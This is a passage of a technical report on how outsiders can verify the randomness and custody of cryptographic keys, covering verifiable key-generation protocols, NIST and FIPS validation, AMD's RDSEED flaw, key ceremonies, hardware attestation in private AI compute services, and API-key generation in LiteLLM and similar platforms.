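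Blackburn and Galbraith had already proposed in *Certification of Secure RSA Keys* (1999) that a user and a certificate authority generate an RSA key together, so that the authority could be convinced of the key's quality without learning much about its private half. Juels and Guajardo followed in 2002 with a protocol meant to withstand both a malicious cryptographic library and a signer who deliberately makes a weak key in order to disown signatures later. Unlike the 2013 protocol, it also stops a device from producing malformed keys, such as those whose modulus has more than two prime factors. The extra proofs make it much slower. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues estimate that it would take over 40 minutes on the home router that ran their 2013 protocol in under two.

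Blazy, Towa and Vergnaud, in *Public-Key Generation with Verifiable Randomness*, found gaps in the 2002 work. The 2002 security model considers one key at a time, so it does not cover many devices with related randomness, which is how the shared primes found in 2012 arose. The protocol's commitments and proofs hide the device's secrets only if the device has good randomness, which is what is in doubt. A malicious device could still leak a few bits of the private key through the public key.

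The protocol by Blazy and colleagues leaves the device almost no choices. The device condenses its randomness into a secret, commits to it, and combines it with the authority's number to get a seed. For an RSA key, it expands the seed into a list of candidates and has to use the first two that pass a test for primes. It sends the rejected candidates to the authority, which can confirm that none of them was prime. A malicious device can still abandon a run and start again until the public key happens to contain the bits it wants to leak, which Blazy and colleagues consider unavoidable. Leaking ten bits this way takes about a thousand attempts, so the authority can discourage it with a fee or growing delays. Like the 2013 protocol, this one does not protect against an attacker who listens in while the device creates its key.

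*Non-Interactive Provably Secure Attestations for Arbitrary RSA Prime Generation Algorithms* (Benhamouda, Ferradi and colleagues, 2017) describes a narrower kind of proof. It lets a key's owner prove that the key's primes came from a stated algorithm, without exchanging messages with the verifier. Blazy and colleagues point out that such work concerns a key's structure and not its entropy. A key generated by the stated algorithm from a guessable seed would pass.

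### Similar checks in Bitcoin wallets

A hardware wallet is a small device that creates and stores the secret controlling someone's bitcoins. On 30 July 2026, a thief emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses of about $70 million in 41 minutes. According to The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), Galaxy Research tied the theft to Coldcard wallets. A build error in March 2021 had made their firmware use a software random number generator, seeded from the chip's ID and timers, instead of the hardware one. The manufacturer estimates that secrets created on one older model have about 40 bits of entropy, instead of the 128 that owners expected. The link to the theft is still circumstantial, because nobody has publicly reconstructed a victim's secret.

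The manufacturer says that this bug alone does not endanger owners who made their secret with at least 50 private dice rolls. Fifty rolls provide about 129 bits of entropy (50 × log₂ 6), so these owners in effect acted as their own entropy authority.

Trezor, another maker, automates the idea in its *Entropy check*. The wallet commits to a random value, and a program on the owner's computer then sends another. The wallet derives a candidate secret from both and reports the candidate's public keys. Each time the program rejects a candidate, the wallet has to reveal its random value, and the program rebuilds the candidate to check the public keys. The program stops after a random number of rounds, and the owner keeps the last candidate, which the program never rebuilds. To avoid being caught, a cheating wallet has to guess which candidate will be last. The method needs no cryptographic proofs,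 but Trezor supplies both the wallet and the program, so it protects owners against counterfeit or tampered devices more than against Trezor.

### Why this suits model-signing keys but not API keys

A company that publishes AI models could easily use such a protocol for its model-signing key. It rarely creates that key, so an extra second does not matter, and an authority can sign the public half. Anyone who downloads a model could then check the authority's signature along with the publisher's. Two or three authorities with no ties to the publisher would be better than one. The publisher would have to make a new key, because the protocol cannot be used to verify how an existing one was generated, and would need hardware that supports the protocol. Many companies keep such keys in a hardware security module, a device that creates and uses keys without releasing them, and a module that generates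 keys only by its own procedure cannot mix in an authority's number.

General searches for verifiable key generation found no AI company that uses it. A search aimed at individual companies might still find one.

Ordinary API keys gain little from the protocol. It mainly lets the authority vouch for a secret without seeing it, but the service that issues an API key sees the whole key when it creates it and again with every request. An API key also has no public half for an authority to check and sign. A customer who distrusted the service's generator could send in their own random string, with no need for proofs, but the service would still see it, so a better remedy is to stop sharing the secret.

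### Secrets that the customer makes

A customer can create a key pair, keep the private half and register the public half with the service. To log in, the customer's program signs a new message each time and the service checks the signature. GitHub's SSH keys work this way. A thief who copies the service's database gets only public keys. The key's security depends on the customer's random generator rather than the service's, as it did for the GitHub users with identical Debian keys. But the service, or an auditor working with it, can test the registered public keys for known flaws.

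The internet standard RFC 9449 (DPoP) applies the same idea to access tokens. The client creates a key pair, and the service writes a fingerprint of the public key into each token it issues. With every request, the client sends the token and a signed note giving the request's address, method and time. The service accepts the token only if the key that signed the note matches the fingerprint, so a token copied from a log is useless by itself. DPoP does not help if someone steals the service's token-signing secret, because the thief can forge a token with any fingerprint.

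Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter offer workload identity federation, which exchanges a signed token from the customer's identity provider for a short-lived access token. OpenAI also accepts an X.509 certificate, which links a public key to a name. The customer registers a trusted root certificate with OpenAI, and the customer's program uses its private key to prove that it owns the certificate it presents.

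The resulting token is still a bearer token, meaning that the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* states that a token issued for a certificate is not bound to that certificate and does not use DPoP. The program must also send an accepted certificate with each request, but OpenAI checks the two separately, so a thief could use the token with any accepted certificate. OpenAI does not check whether the certificate's issuer has revoked it.

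| Company | What the customer's program presents | How long the access token lasts | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed token from an identity provider | Up to an hour, and never longer than the token presented | The access token |
| OpenAI | X.509 certificate | Up to an hour, and never longer than the certificate | The access token and an accepted certificate |
| Anthropic | Signed token from an identity provider | One minute to 24 hours; one hour by default | The access token |
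| Anthropic | Proof from Apple's App Attest service that an iPhone or Mac app is genuine | One hour | The access token |
| OpenRouter | Signed token from an identity provider | "Short-lived" | The access token |

OpenRouter limits federation to its Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex, is in beta. Anthropic also caps the access token's lifetime at twice the time left on the token the customer presents. A token with ten minutes left can therefore provide up to 20 minutes of access at Anthropic but only ten at OpenAI. Customers who use Claude through AWS can still generate ordinary keys, but AWS also points them to Anthropic libraries that create short-term ones.

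### Auditing a federated login

Federation moves much of the auditor's work to the identity provider, because tokens signed with the provider's key now give access to the customer's AI account. The provider normally publishes the public half of that key on the web, so an auditor can test it for weak and shared keys. After a provider withdraws a key, OpenAI may still accept tokens signed with it for up to ten minutes, because it keeps a copy of the provider's public keys for that long. If the customer uploaded the public keys by hand, OpenAI trusts them until the customer replaces them.

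The auditor should also read the rules that determine which tokens the service accepts. A rule that ends in a wildcard may be meant for a single code repository but admit tokens from every repository whose name begins the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers to make their rules as specific as they can.

Old keys can remain in use unnoticed after a customer switches to federation. If a program's environment still contains an Anthropic API key, Anthropic's software uses that key and ignores the federation settings. The program works normally, so the customer may believe that the long-lived key is gone. Anthropic's `ant auth status` command shows which credential the software is using. OpenAI's Codex uses federation if both are present. But OpenAI does not accept federated tokens for its administrative functions, so a customer who automates those still needs an admin API key.

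## Laboratory validation, audit reports and witnessed key ceremonies

Customers who cannot take part in making a key have to rely on others to inspect the process. A laboratory can examine the internals of a random number generator, an accounting firm can check how a company handles its keys, and witnesses can watch staff create an important key. Each of them sees only part of how a secret is generated, stored and used, and the customer often receives only their certificate.

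### NIST's standards for random generators

NIST's SP 800-90 series has three parts. SP 800-90A specifies the approved algorithms for stretching a seed, a list that once included Dual EC. SP 800-90B covers entropy sources and rates them by min-entropy. SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions*, explains how to combine the algorithms with entropy sources. It took the longest to finish, and NIST published the final version on 25 September 2025. NIST is now revising SP 800-90A, partly to remove inconsistencies with SP 800-90C.

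The final text of SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), defines four designs. An RBG1 generator receives its seed once, over a physically secure channel, and cannot get fresh entropy afterwards. An RBG2 generator has its own entropy source and can reseed from it later. An RBG3 generator must have an entropy source built from dedicated hardware, and supplies a full bit of entropy with every bit of output. The RBGC design is a tree of generators on one computing platform, in which each generator seeds the ones below it.

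The standard also puts a number on "nobody can tell the output from random". An attacker who can do 2ʷ computations, and who has to say whether some bits came from the generator or from a perfect source, should be right with a probability of at most

½ + 2ʷ⁻ˢ⁻¹ + ε

where *s* is the generator's security strength in bits and ε is at most 2⁻³². A coin flip would be right half the time. Against a 128-bit generator, 2¹⁰⁰ computations improve those odds by only 2⁻²⁹, or one in 537 million, apart from ε.

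This holds only if the operator meets the conditions, and a laboratory cannot test them all. Barker and colleagues use "shall" for requirements that a laboratory can check by running the generator or reading its code, and "must" for those it may be unable to test, such as a system administrator's duties.

### How a laboratory tests an entropy source

Under SP 800-90B, the laboratory collects a million raw noise samples in one run and another million from 1,000 restarts. The restarts can expose a source that begins the same way every time, like the Linux systems that Heninger and colleagues started 1,000 times.

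NIST's software then estimates the min-entropy. For samples that may depend on one another it runs ten estimators and keeps the lowest result. The simplest estimator finds the most common value and the fraction *p* of the *L* samples that have it. It adds a margin for sampling error and takes the logarithm:

*u* = *p* + 2.576 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*L* − 1))

min-entropy = −log₂ *u*

If one value makes up 400,000 of a million samples, *u* is 0.4013 and the estimate is 1.317 bits per sample.

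Hall (2021) notes in *SP 800-90B Entropy Source Validation Workshop* that these estimators rest on statistical assumptions. Hashed counters would pass them, as they pass tests on finished keys, so the laboratory also analyses the source's design and operation. atsec, a company that runs such a laboratory, also includes the processing of the noise and the source's self-tests in this review (*Cryptographic Testing*). According to NIST's *Entropy Validation Server* (2016), the agency's server then runs the estimators on the submitted samples, and a reviewer reads the documents and decides whether the case is good enough.

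Sources can also fail after the laboratory has finished. Kelsey, in *Health tests in 90B*, gives the example of oscillators that lock together and stop producing noise. The standard therefore requires the source to test itself at start-up and while it runs. One of these tests raises an alarm when the same value comes up too many times in a row. For a source with *H* bits of min-entropy per sample and a false-alarm rate of 2⁻²⁰, the limit is

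1 + (20 / *H*, rounded up)

which is 20 repeats for a source with 1.07 bits per sample.

Published entropy claims differ widely. AMD (2024) describes several families of its processors, which get their noise from circuits called ring oscillators. Programs read the processed noise through the RDSEED instruction. AMD credits each 128-bit block with 0.66 to 1.63 bits of min-entropy, depending on the processor. These figures seem deliberately low, because AMD tells users to suspect a fault if NIST's software finds less than 5 bits in each byte of raw noise. NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E183* (2024), which covers AMD's newer "Turin" server processors and some relatives, credits RDSEED with 29 bits of entropy in every 32.

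| Processors | Credited min-entropy | Output needed for a 256-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen V1xxxx | 0.66 bits per 128-bit block | 391 blocks, or 6,256 bytes |
| EPYC 9xx4 | 1.07 bits per 128-bit block | 239 blocks, or 3,824 bytes |
| Ryzen V3xxx | 1.63 bits per 128-bit block | 158 blocks, or 2,528 bytes |
| EPYC "Turin" | 29 bits per 32-bit output | 9 outputs, or 36 bytes |

A program that reads 36 bytes from the older processors therefore gets very little validated entropy, even though the instruction has the same name on the newer ones.

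### AMD's RDSEED flaw

RDSEED returns a number and a flag. If the flag is 1, the number is good. If it is 0, the program must discard the number and try again. In October 2025, 13 months after NIST issued the certificate for Turin, Price (2025), in *x86/amd*, told Linux developers that RDSEED on these processors could return zero and report success. Under heavy load, this happened in more than 10% of the calls that reported success. Price reproduced it reliably by running two threads on every core, one calling RDSEED constantly and the other filling about 90% of the memory.

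AMD confirmed the fault in its Zen 5 processors and found that it affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form.

If a service on such a machine built each 32-byte API key directly from eight 32-bit reads, and each read had an independent one-in-ten chance of a false zero, 57% of its keys would contain at least one block of four zero bytes. One key in 100 million would be all zeros, so the min-entropy would fall from 256 bits to about 27. Most keys would still be far too hard to guess, but about one in 2,300 would have 96 random bits or fewer. If the false zeros came in bursts, weak keys would be more common.

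A customer who looked at a few such keys in hexadecimal would probably notice the zeros. If the service used the reads to seed a generator, the output would look normal and the zeros would be hidden. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains the random number generator in Linux, made the same point in a reply to Price about RDRAND, a related instruction that passes its output through an algorithm before returning it.

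The Linux kernel's random number generator had plenty of margin. Donenfeld calculated that even if RDSEED were its only source, which is never the case, the kernel would take in 768 bits before its first output. Losing a tenth of them would still leave more than two and a half times the 256 it needs. Once it was clear that the fault did not affect the 64-bit form of RDSEED, Donenfeld concluded that it did not affect the generator on 64-bit kernels at all, in a message that Snowhill (2025) quotes in *x86/amd*. Programs that called RDSEED directly lacked this protection.

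AMD offered three workarounds: use the 64-bit form, hide the instruction from software, or treat every zero as a failure and try again. The third adds almost no overhead, since a working 32-bit read returns zero only once in 4.3 billion calls. Linux developers merged a fix on 28 October 2025, and AMD released corrected processor code between then and late December. But the corrections usually reach a machine through its manufacturer, and a contributor to FreeBSD, another operating system, noted that not every manufacturer had passed them on. An auditor can check whether a machine has the correction by comparing its processor's code revision with the one in AMD's bulletin.

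NIST's page for the Turin certificate has no note about the flaw and lists the source as open for reuse, so makers of other products can cite the certificate without having the source tested again. The certificate may still be accurate about the noise. For the earlier processors, AMD describes tests on samples from the raw-noise interface. If the laboratory tested Turin the same way, it never tested the reporting of failures to a program on a busy machine, which was the part that failed.

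### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A module can be a device, a chip or a software library, and its maker defines the boundary of what the certificate will cover. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends its report to NIST's validation programme, which issues the certificate. According to NIST's *Caveats*, the caveat "interim validation" on a certificate means that the laboratory did the full tests but NIST checked the report only for completeness.

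Testing a random generator includes supplying it with known seeds and comparing its output with the correct answers. This shows that the algorithm works, but gives no information about the seeds the module will receive in use. Since November 2020, NIST has also required evidence about the entropy source if the module has one. Software libraries usually don't, because they take their seed from the operating system.

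NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025) covers the validated module of OpenSSL, the library that Debian's maintainers broke in 2006, and includes the caveat "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs (e.g., keys)." An SSP, or sensitive security parameter, is anything whose exposure or alteration would weaken the module. NIST attaches this caveat when the seed comes from outside the module's boundary and nobody in the programme has evaluated it. Under NIST's March 2024 version of the rule, the maker must state how much entropy it believes the module receives and justify the figure. NIST refuses validation only if it knows the amount is below 112 bits. SafeLogic, which sells validated modules, writes that most software modules have historically fallen under this rule.

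A certificate also applies to particular versions. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists three validated versions of the module: 3.0.8 and 3.0.9, whose certificates ran until 21 September 2026, and 3.1.2, whose certificate runs until March 2030. Version 3.1.2 has a flaw: the time it takes to compute an ECDSA signature can leak information about the key. OpenSSL has fixed this in later releases, but advises users of the validated module not to make ECDSA signatures where an attacker could be running programs in the same data centre. Many AI services run in shared data centres, and ECDSA is commonly used to sign tokens. Until NIST finishes its review of version 3.5.4, an operator who needs both a certificate and the fix has to find another module.

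A program may not use the validated module even when the right version is installed. OpenSSL's *OSSL_PROVIDER-FIPS* requires the calling program to ask for validated algorithms by including `fips=yes` in its requests. A program could also seed an ordinary generator with four bytes from a validated one, which would leave every key with at most 32 bits of entropy, or it could generate a strong key and write it to a log. The certificate remains valid in both cases because the code that calls the module is outside the module's boundary.

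Laboratories also miss flaws inside the modules they validate. Taiwan's weak Citizen Digital Certificate keys came from certified smart cards. Because of these gaps, an auditor of an AI service should ask for the module's certificate number and version, the certificate of the entropy source that seeds it, and the code that connects them to the key-issuing program. The providers' customer documentation contains none of this.

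### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

AI companies advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Both cover how a company runs its security, so API keys are a small part of what the examiner looks at.

In a SOC 2 engagement, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. For example, it might check whether the company withdrew access on time for a sample of employees who left. Under the guidance for the access criteria, a company should protect cryptographic keys when it generates, stores, uses and destroys them, and choose suitable modules and key lengths. But the company writes its own controls to meet the criteria,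 and the firm tests those.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. One of the 93 controls in the 2022 edition calls for rules on cryptography, including key management. A company can leave out a control if it explains why in its Statement of Applicability. The certificate lists little beyond the company's name, the scope and the dates.

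Neither scheme sets a minimum entropy, names an approved random generator or requires the examiner to read code. A company could generate keys from a 32-bit seed and pass both, unless one of its own controls ruled this out and the examiner tested that control. The reports are better evidence of how a company handles a secret after generating it, such as who can reach the signing keys and how often it replaces them.

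OpenAI and Anthropic announce SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates on their trust portals, and Google Cloud and Hugging Face announce SOC 2 reports. Companies give the full SOC 2 reports to customers and prospective customers, normally under a confidentiality agreement, so researchers and the public cannot check what the auditor tested. Some companies also publish a SOC 3 report, a short version with the auditor's opinion but without the individual tests. A customer who obtains the full report should check that its scope includes the system that issues API keys, then look for controls on key generation in the list of tests. A statement that the company generates token-signing keys in a validated hardware module, and that the auditor inspected its configuration, would be useful evidence, but a statement that the company encrypts customer data would not.

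### How a key ceremony works

Some keys are so important that their owners create them in front of witnesses, in a key ceremony. A certificate authority, for example, issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It creates its root key this way because anyone who stole the key could impersonate any site.

Before the ceremony, the staff write a script that lists every step, including the commands. They gather in a secure room with a computer that has never been connected to a network, and check the software's hash against a published value. An operator reads out each command and types it, and a witness ticks it off. A hardware security module generates the key pair, and the staff record the public key. They then divide the means of using the private key among several people, seal the equipment in numbered bags and sign the log. A camera may record everything.

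Staff can divide custody of a secret with Shamir's secret sharing, a common method. The secret is the value at 0 of a line with a random slope, and the holders get the line's values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 11, a secret of 7 and a slope of 3 give the shares 10, 2 and 5. The first two holders can subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 mod 11, and then subtract the slope from the first share to find the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits one share equally well. Staff can require three or more holders by using a curve instead of a line.

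Certificate authorities must follow the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where they and browser makers agree on minimum standards. For a root key, the authority must prepare and follow a script, and an independent auditor must witness the ceremony or have a video of all of it. The auditor then reports on whether the authority followed its procedure. When an authority creates a lower-ranking key for itself, the *CA Key Pair Generation* section of the rules only recommends the script and the witness or video. In every case, the authority must work in a secured place, keep a log, generate the key in a suitable cryptographic module, and ensure that nobody acts alone or knows the whole secret.

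The witness sees that staff followed the script on a particular module, and can record its model, firmware version and certificate number. Nobody in the room can see the module's entropy source, so a module with a weak generator would produce a weak key even if staff made no mistakes. Entropy from dice rolls or an entropy authority would reduce this risk, if the module accepts either.

### Sigstore's public ceremony

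Sigstore is a free service that lets software developers and some publishers of AI models sign their files without keeping long-lived keys. Its users need a trust root, a fixed starting point for checking everything else. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced that the project would create one on a live video stream on 18 June 2021. The five keyholders were Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway of Red Hat, Marina Moore of New York University, Santiago Torres-Arias of Purdue University and Dan Lorenc of Google. Red Hat later described how the five created their keys on the stream and published the public halves on GitHub.

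Unlike a certificate authority's ceremony, in which a single private key is divided, the plan had each of the five keyholders generate a separate key on a hardware token. All five were to sign the first version of a file listing the trusted keys, and any later change would need three signatures. Red Hat had two keyholders and the other organisations had one each, so at least two organisations had to agree to any change. An attacker would need to steal three tokens or exploit three weak keys. Three weak keys are more likely if all the tokens are the same model and share a faulty generator.

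Anyone watching the stream could check the public keys as they appeared. An older version of Sigstore's ceremony playbook gives each token a folder named after its serial number. The folder holds the public key and the token's attestation certificates, which tie the key to the hardware. A script lets reviewers verify the files before accepting them. The playbook also calls for the project to replace the trusted list before it expires, and Sigstore planned to rotate keyholders after about a year and a half on average. People who missed the stream can still examine the signatures and the history of changes, which is more than most certificate authorities offer. However, they have to take the keyholders' word for how those keyholders have looked after the tokens since the ceremony.

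A publisher that signs models through Sigstore relies on Sigstore's key ceremony. A publisher with its own long-lived model-signing key would need to hold a separate ceremony, and whether any AI company has published a record of one remains to be checked. Some certificate authorities already accept a signed report from an approved auditor who watched a software company generate its signing key in a hardware module. A model publisher could commission a similar report and post it beside the public key. A service could also have an auditor witness the creation of its token-signing secret, and that one ceremony could cover every token signed with it, although no one could witness the creation of millions of individual API keys.

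## Hardware attestation of where a key was made

A witness at a key ceremony can record which device created a key. Some devices can also produce an attestation, a statement signed with a key built into the hardware, which may describe where another key came from or which code a machine is running. Anyone with the statement can check it long afterward without visiting the room.

### Checking a key in a cloud HSM

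Google and Microsoft rent out keys held in hardware security modules made by Marvell. When a Google customer creates such a key, the module signs a statement about it. According to Google's API description, as reproduced by the cloud-software company Pulumi, customers can use the statement to verify the key's attributes "independently of Google".

The signature is worth something only if it came from a genuine module, so certificates connect the module to its manufacturer. Thales' *Verifying HSM Authenticity or Key Attestation* describes a typical chain. The manufacturer's key certifies a key unique to one module, that key certifies a second key on the same module, and the second key certifies the customer's key. According to Google Cloud's *Verifying attestations*, Google supplies certificates from both itself and the manufacturer. A customer can then check a key in four steps:

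1. Download the statement and its certificates from Google, and the root certificate from Marvell.
2. Check every signature, from Marvell's root down to the statement. Google provides an open-source script for this.
3. Compare the public key in the statement with the one in use. PKI Consortium's *GCP CloudHSM*, an independent guide, includes this step, which stops someone from presenting a genuine statement about a different key.
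4. Read the attributes, above all whether the module generated the key or imported it, and whether the key can be exported.

Microsoft provides a command that fetches the statement and a script that checks the certificates and prints the attributes.

A company that publishes AI models could post such a statement next to its public key. People who download a model would follow the same steps, but in the third they would compare the attested key with the one that verifies the model's signature. Sectigo, a certificate authority, already tells customers how to create a signing key in Google's modules and export the attestation. FMD, a small open-source project, describes a similar arrangement for the key that signs its Android app. The maintainer exports the certificate chain from a smart-card HSM to a file, which users can check without owning the hardware.

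The attestation does not cover who can use the key. A thief who takes over the publisher's cloud account could use the module to sign altered weights without extracting the key. The attestation also does not measure the module's entropy, so Taiwan's weak smart-card keys could have come with accurate attestations.

This kind of attestation doesn't help with API keys, because the service has to send the whole string to the customer. But a service that signs tokens with a key pair could publish an attestation for its signing key.

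### Keys created inside attested code

A language model has to process prompts in readable form, so whoever runs the computer can normally read them. Several companies try to prevent this with a protected execution environment, a part of the machine (often a whole virtual machine) that the processor isolates from the operator. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software the environment starts with.

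WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta built to summarise private messages and perform similar tasks, uses AMD processors for this. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, explain how a phone connects to it:

1. Software inside the virtual machine generates a key pair.
2. A security processor on the AMD chip signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the public key.
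3. The phone checks that AMD certified the signing key, that the internet company Cloudflare has signed the same measurement, and that the hash matches the public key it received.
4. The phone and the virtual machine agree on keys for the session. Only a machine that has the private key can complete this exchange.

If the hardware works as intended, the phone can verify that the private key belongs to a program with a known hash, and Meta's administrators cannot read the key.

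A service can also keep a key elsewhere and let only attested code use it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this in Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI tasks for phones. The long-lived private key stays in Google's Keystore, and the phone's software contains the public half. Keystore decrypts for a front-end server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. Servers further inside the system generate their own key pairs when they start, and Borg Prime signs tokens for those too. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the attestation, whereas a WhatsApp phone checks it directly.

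In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, each server has a key pair whose private half is protected by the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips. The phone itself checks that a server's attested software appears in a public log before encrypting a request to that server. Apple publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would also run on Google Cloud. Apple's requirements are unchanged, according to a statement quoted in Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud*, but the new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Users whose requests go there have to trust those companies' hardware as well as Apple's design. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to update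 its security guide later in the year, and an auditor should check the updated guide for how the new servers create and protect their keys.

| Service | Who makes the key that protects a request | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect | What the operator logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's servers | The server | The phone | Software images | Measurements of the software |
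| WhatsApp Private Processing | The protected virtual machine, with the phone | The phone | Software images, but not the model weights | Hashes of software, models and prompts; identities of approved processors |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google, which keeps the long-lived key in Keystore; phone and server add one-time keys | Borg Prime | Hashes; the full check requires access from Google | Hashes of server programs |

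### What outside reviewers found

Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine Private Processing before its launch. Six Trail of Bits consultants worked on it for 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, with access to the source code and running machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists the 28 problems they found, eight of them of high severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed. NCC Group's review took 115 person-days, mostly reading source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 problems from that review, and Meta fixed 16 of them. The review did not cover how AMD, Cloudflare and other outside companies manage their own keys.

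The most important findings on keys concerned old attestations. The virtual machine replaced its key pair every five minutes, but the accompanying certificate was valid for a year and the attestation report was not tied to a particular connection, so an attacker who stole one private key could have kept impersonating the service. Meta first shortened the certificate's life to ten minutes. That alone would not have stopped the attacker, because the virtual machine signs its own certificate and AMD's report covers the public key but not the dates, so anyone with the private key could sign a new certificate with later dates. Meta also started including a random number from the phone in each report, so a report made for one connection fails in the next.

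Trail of Bits and NCC Group both found that the phone accepted the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with the version in AMD's certificate, so old, compromised firmware could have passed as up to date. Meta fixed the problem. Trail of Bits had rated it high severity and NCC Group low, so an auditor should read a finding's description as well as its rating.

Other flaws let software bypass the checks. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the phone verified Cloudflare's signature only if the server sent one, so a server could skip that check by omitting the signature. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes configuration files and hardware tables that the virtual machine loaded although the measurement did not cover them. A malicious insider could have used them to run other code or read memory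 while the attestation remained valid. Meta fixed all three problems.

Outsiders still cannot rebuild the virtual machine's image from public source code and compare hashes. Hess and colleagues called the public record an append-only ledger, but Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that Cloudflare appeared only to sign and publish hashes, without the structure that would reveal a deleted entry.

NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, in 100 person-days between April and September 2025. The review excluded the AMD-based platform that the protected servers run on. Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. All were marked "Reported" rather than fixed, though Google was working on several. In one, the protocol between phone and server did not verify a complete record of its own messages, so it might be open to attack. Another was that the checks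 on the certificates Android phones use to attest their keys were weak.

Anderson and colleagues also tried Google's instructions for auditors. The instructions did not explain how to tell whether the keys that approve Google's software were the right ones, so a check could have passed with an attacker's keys. Only Google and auditors it gives internal access could verify which software was running. The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but Google as an organisation could still have Borg Prime approve a modified server. Google says later versions will allow deeper independent checks. Trail of Bits lists a separate audit of the system's server memory, dated September 2026.

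### Seeds, chip makers and physical access

An attestation report identifies the program that made a key but does not measure the seed the program used. None of NCC Group's 21 findings on WhatsApp concerns how the virtual machine seeds its random generator. Hess and colleagues warned of a related risk, that someone who could tamper with a server's memory might make the operating system reuse an earlier random state and so repeat values meant to be fresh. Meta had only partly dealt with this risk by the end of the review, because its operating system did not yet support all the recommended protections.

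An attestation would also have remained valid on a processor with AMD's RDSEED flaw, but the attestation report includes the version of the processor's microcode. Once AMD released a fix, a client could refuse to connect to machines without it. WhatsApp's client already enforces minimum versions.

Attested services give auditors some evidence about randomness that API keys do not. If the company publishes its software images, a researcher can look up which generator the program calls. An auditor could also collect public keys from many machines and test them for shared primes. WhatsApp's virtual machines used 3,072-bit RSA keys when NCC Group examined them, and one machine replacing its key every five minutes would make 288 a day.

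The signature on a report is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's key management. AMD puts a secret into each chip during production, and the chip derives its signing key from that secret. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, AMD keeps a copy of every chip's secret so that it can certify the keys. An AMD insider, or anyone who stole those copies, could forge reports. AMD's certificates last seven years, and AMD cannot revoke an individual chip's certificate.

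The reviewers found that a WhatsApp phone would accept a report from any genuine AMD processor, even one Meta didn't own. Someone who had extracted the key from one chip, as academic researchers have done, could have used it to impersonate Meta's servers from elsewhere. They would also have had to get past a separate layer of encryption that ends at Meta's gateway. Meta now publishes the identities of its approved processors in an external log, which Hess and colleagues counted as a partial fix. Meta also plans to add cryptographic proof of which machine is answering.

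Researchers published further physical attacks in 2025, and Trail of Bits notes that they affect both AMD's and Intel's technology. AMD does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks, but a data centre's operator has physical access to every machine in it. A customer worried about a dishonest operator therefore needs evidence about locks, cameras and the custody of processors, which an attestation report cannot provide. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta document each processor's chain of custody and eventually let outsiders verify its physical security.

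## Code reviews of AI platforms that issue tokens

An attestation can identify the program that made a key, but someone still has to read the program to learn where its random numbers come from. The code that creates API keys and login tokens is public for many AI platforms, since organisations that run their own chat service or model gateway often install open-source software. An auditor can find the function that makes a key, see which generator it calls and how many random bytes it uses, and work out the entropy without collecting any keys.

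### How LiteLLM and Open WebUI make API keys

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. An organisation that runs it can give its staff LiteLLM keys and keep the model companies' own keys on the server. In a copy of the code from April 2025, each LiteLLM key is the prefix `sk-` followed by the output of Python's `secrets.token_urlsafe(16)`. This function takes 16 bytes from the operating system's secure random generator, so a key has 128 bits of entropy. The bytes are encoded as 22 Base64 characters, and the last character carries only two bits, so it is always A, Q, g or w.

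LiteLLM stores a hash of the key and, unless the operator turns this off, a label with the key's last four characters so that staff can tell keys apart. The label reveals 3 × 6 + 2 = 20 bits of the key, leaving 108 unknown. A thief who stole the database and made 10¹⁵ guesses a second for a year would have about a one in ten billion chance of finding a given key.

The same function also accepts a key supplied by the caller and uses it unchanged, so the 128 bits apply only to keys that LiteLLM generates. Before saving a new key's record, the function writes the record to the debug log with the key in plain text. Unless something filters the log, an operator who turns on debug logging keeps a readable copy of every new key.

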